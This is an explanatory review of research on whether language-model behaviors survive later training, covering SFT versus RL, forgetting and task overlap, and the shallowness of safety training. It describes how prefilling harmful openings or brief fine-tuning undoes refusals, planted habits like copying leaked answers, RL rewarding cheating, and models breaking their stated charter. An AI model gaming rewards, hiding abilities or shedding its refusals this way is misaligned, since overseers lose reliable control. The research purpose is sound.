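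Another experiment labeled each question with a year. The SFT data contained three policies, which answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the examples, respectively. RL on questions labeled 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, but the 2025 policy, which was more common in the SFT data, rose to 81 percent. RL on questions labeled 2026 then raised the 2026 policy to 96 percent. The model refused every question labeled 2027 throughout.

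Both outcomes fit the toy model. The reward determined which policies could win, and the starting mixture determined which one did when several earned the same reward. However, the researchers designed the policies to be separate and easy to recognize, whereas ordinary behaviors blend into one another, and training on one can change the others. Geodesic cautions that its toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. It proposes testing this by giving models a harmless trait, such as calling software bugs goblins, and tracking that trait through RL.

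SFT raises the logit of the example's token by the learning rate times (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. For a token with a probability of 0.01, (1 − p) is 0.99, while the corresponding factor in RL is 0.01 times the advantage. SFT therefore pushes far harder toward outputs the model would rarely produce.

Much of the forgetting under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may come from training on tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such tokens were common in SFT data and largely absent from the model's own outputs. Leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

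The pressure account explains why the opinions in *Value Drifts* lasted through preference training that hardly opposed them, and it may explain why the two versions of Gemini scored similarly. It explains the effects of benign fine-tuning less well. Training on mathematics puts no direct pressure on a model's refusals, because the examples don't involve a choice between refusing and complying, yet the model often loses some of those refusals.

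### How much the old and new tasks share

How much a network forgets one task while learning another depends on what the two tasks share inside the network. In image classification, Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2020 that networks forgot more when the two tasks were moderately similar than when they were very similar or very different. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reproduced this in two-layer networks.

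*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explains why forgetting is worst at intermediate task similarity, using a network of two hidden units that learns two tasks in turn. Each task needs only one unit, so after the first task one unit is active and the other is almost inactive. If the second task is unrelated, training mostly recruits the inactive unit. If it is identical, training reuses the active unit with little change. At intermediate similarity, training also reuses the active unit but has to change it more, which damages performance on the first task.

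In a crude version, let s be the similarity, from 0 to 1. Reuse grows with s, and the change a reused unit needs grows with 1 − s. The damage is then roughly

s × (1 − s)

This is zero for unrelated and identical tasks and highest, at 0.25, when s is one half.

The explanation assumes that the network has a spare unit after the first task. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether it does depends on the network's initial weights. When both units had learned the first task redundantly, the second task reused both, however similar it was to the first. Forgetting then fell steadily as the tasks became more similar. Elastic weight consolidation also worked poorly without specialized units, because every weight seemed equally important.

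*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) found nearly the reverse. In its model, forgetting was worst at intermediate task similarity when units had not specialized, but fell steadily as similarity increased when they had. The setups differ, but the disagreement means that we can't predict forgetting from task similarity without knowing more about the network.

Measuring overlap directly seems to predict durability better. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models and compared the gradient for each old question with the gradient for the new data. It ranked the questions whose gradients opposed the new data's gradient by the strength of the conflict. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 48.9 percent of the general-knowledge questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4 percent in the third with the weakest. For medical questions,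 the figures were 62.8 and 20.6 percent.

Overlap can also explain which facts a model forgets. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught models new facts about invented places. Learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece interferes with the knowledge that Milan is in Italy, because the model represents the two names similarly. Replacing "Bergadena" with a random code causes much less forgetting, because the model represents the code less like "Milan". With 10,000 new facts, the overlap measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted how four kinds of name would rank by the forgetting they caused.

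In this example the two names are alike but need different answers. "Similarity" can therefore mean either that tasks use the same parts of a network or that they need the same output from those parts. Forgetting is worst when tasks share the parts but need different outputs.

An intervention gives stronger evidence than these correlations. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that two tasks shared and froze them while training on one task. Performance on the other task was 2 to 84 percent better than after ordinary fine-tuning across all comparisons.

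Model size also affects overlap. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added a rare task to pretraining and measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the task's gradient. The average similarity was 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model and close to zero in a one-billion-parameter model. This may be one reason larger models usually forget less, and it means overlap measured in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

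### Whether the change was deep or shallow

The last predictor is the behavior itself and how the model produces it. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training is often only a few tokens deep. They found that aligned models differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests. When the researchers started a base model's reply with a refusal phrase, the model became much safer. When they started an aligned model's reply with harmful content, the model often produced more of it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most.

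A simple calculation shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose a model begins to comply with 2 percent of harmful requests, and fine-tuning raises that to 60 percent. If nothing later in the reply can stop the model, the rate of harmful answers also rises from 2 to 60 percent. If the model instead has a 30 percent chance of stopping at each of ten later sentences, it completes only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, of the harmful answers it begins, so the rate after the same fine-tuning is 1.7 percent. Qi and colleagues trained models to stop partway, using replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and found them harder to attack.

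The calculation assumes that fine-tuning doesn't affect the later chances of stopping, but training on complete harmful answers would reduce them. A related reason may explain why the more varied refusals in Huang and colleagues' experiments lasted longer.

Fine-tuning can be shallow in another sense, by covering up an ability without removing it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues used artificial tasks to study small transformers whose workings they could inspect. Fine-tuning that seemed to remove an ability had mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of it. Disabling a few components or training a little on a related task brought the ability back.

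Chen and colleagues cite later research in which brief retraining or a carefully chosen prompt revived abilities that language models seemed to have forgotten. The Alice and Bob experiment is a particularly clear case, because accuracy fell to zero on questions the model could still answer under another label. The crew-choosing models that recited their charter while breaking it may be another.

Masking does not always happen, however, and seems to depend on the training method. In 2026, researchers planted habits, such as copying an answer leaked in the prompt, in models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and then tried to train them away. SFT removed most of each habit. DPO usually barely changed it, and RL worked well in some runs and not at all in others. Harmless training afterward generally did not bring back what SFT had removed.

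The toy model explains why RL fails. If a model copies the leaked answer every time, all its samples earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training has no effect, however long the phase lasts. SFT works because it supplies the answer the model never gives. The researchers concluded that the outcome depended on the algorithm, not the data or the compute. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they knew exactly which habit to remove and trained on the same kind of question they had used to plant it. SFT on general safety data might do much worse.

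### What each predictor needs

A predictor is most useful to a developer if it works before the later training takes place.

| Predictor | What someone has to measure | Available before the later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute share | The planned budget for each phase | Yes |
| Distance moved | Outputs of the original and trained models on the same prompts | No, but a partial run gives an early reading |
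| Pressure | How often the behavior and its alternatives appear on the new training tasks, and the reward for each | Yes, if the alternatives show up in samples |
| Overlap | Gradients or internal representations for old and new examples | Yes, for the first part of training |
| Depth | The behavior after supplied openings, changed prompts or brief retraining of a copy | Yes |

Compute share is the easiest predictor to obtain and the least informative. Of the others, only KL divergence requires running the new training, but it also has the broadest quantitative test, across SFT and RL at many settings. A developer could measure it during a short trial run, though the result would apply to the full run only if the model kept changing in the same way.

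Pressure is the most useful measure when later training bears directly on the behavior, as when RL rewards cheating. But the alternatives to the behavior are hard to list, because a way of cheating that never appears in a few thousand samples may still appear and replace the original behavior in a run that draws millions.

For benign fine-tuning, overlap and depth are more relevant than compute share. Overlap is estimated from gradients, which describe small steps from the current weights, so an estimate made at the start becomes less reliable as training continues. Estimating overlap also requires examples of every behavior worth keeping, and nobody has a complete list of these for a general-purpose model. Tests of depth can be run without knowing what the later data will be. They can show that a refusal is fragile, but not how many steps of training on mathematics would break it.
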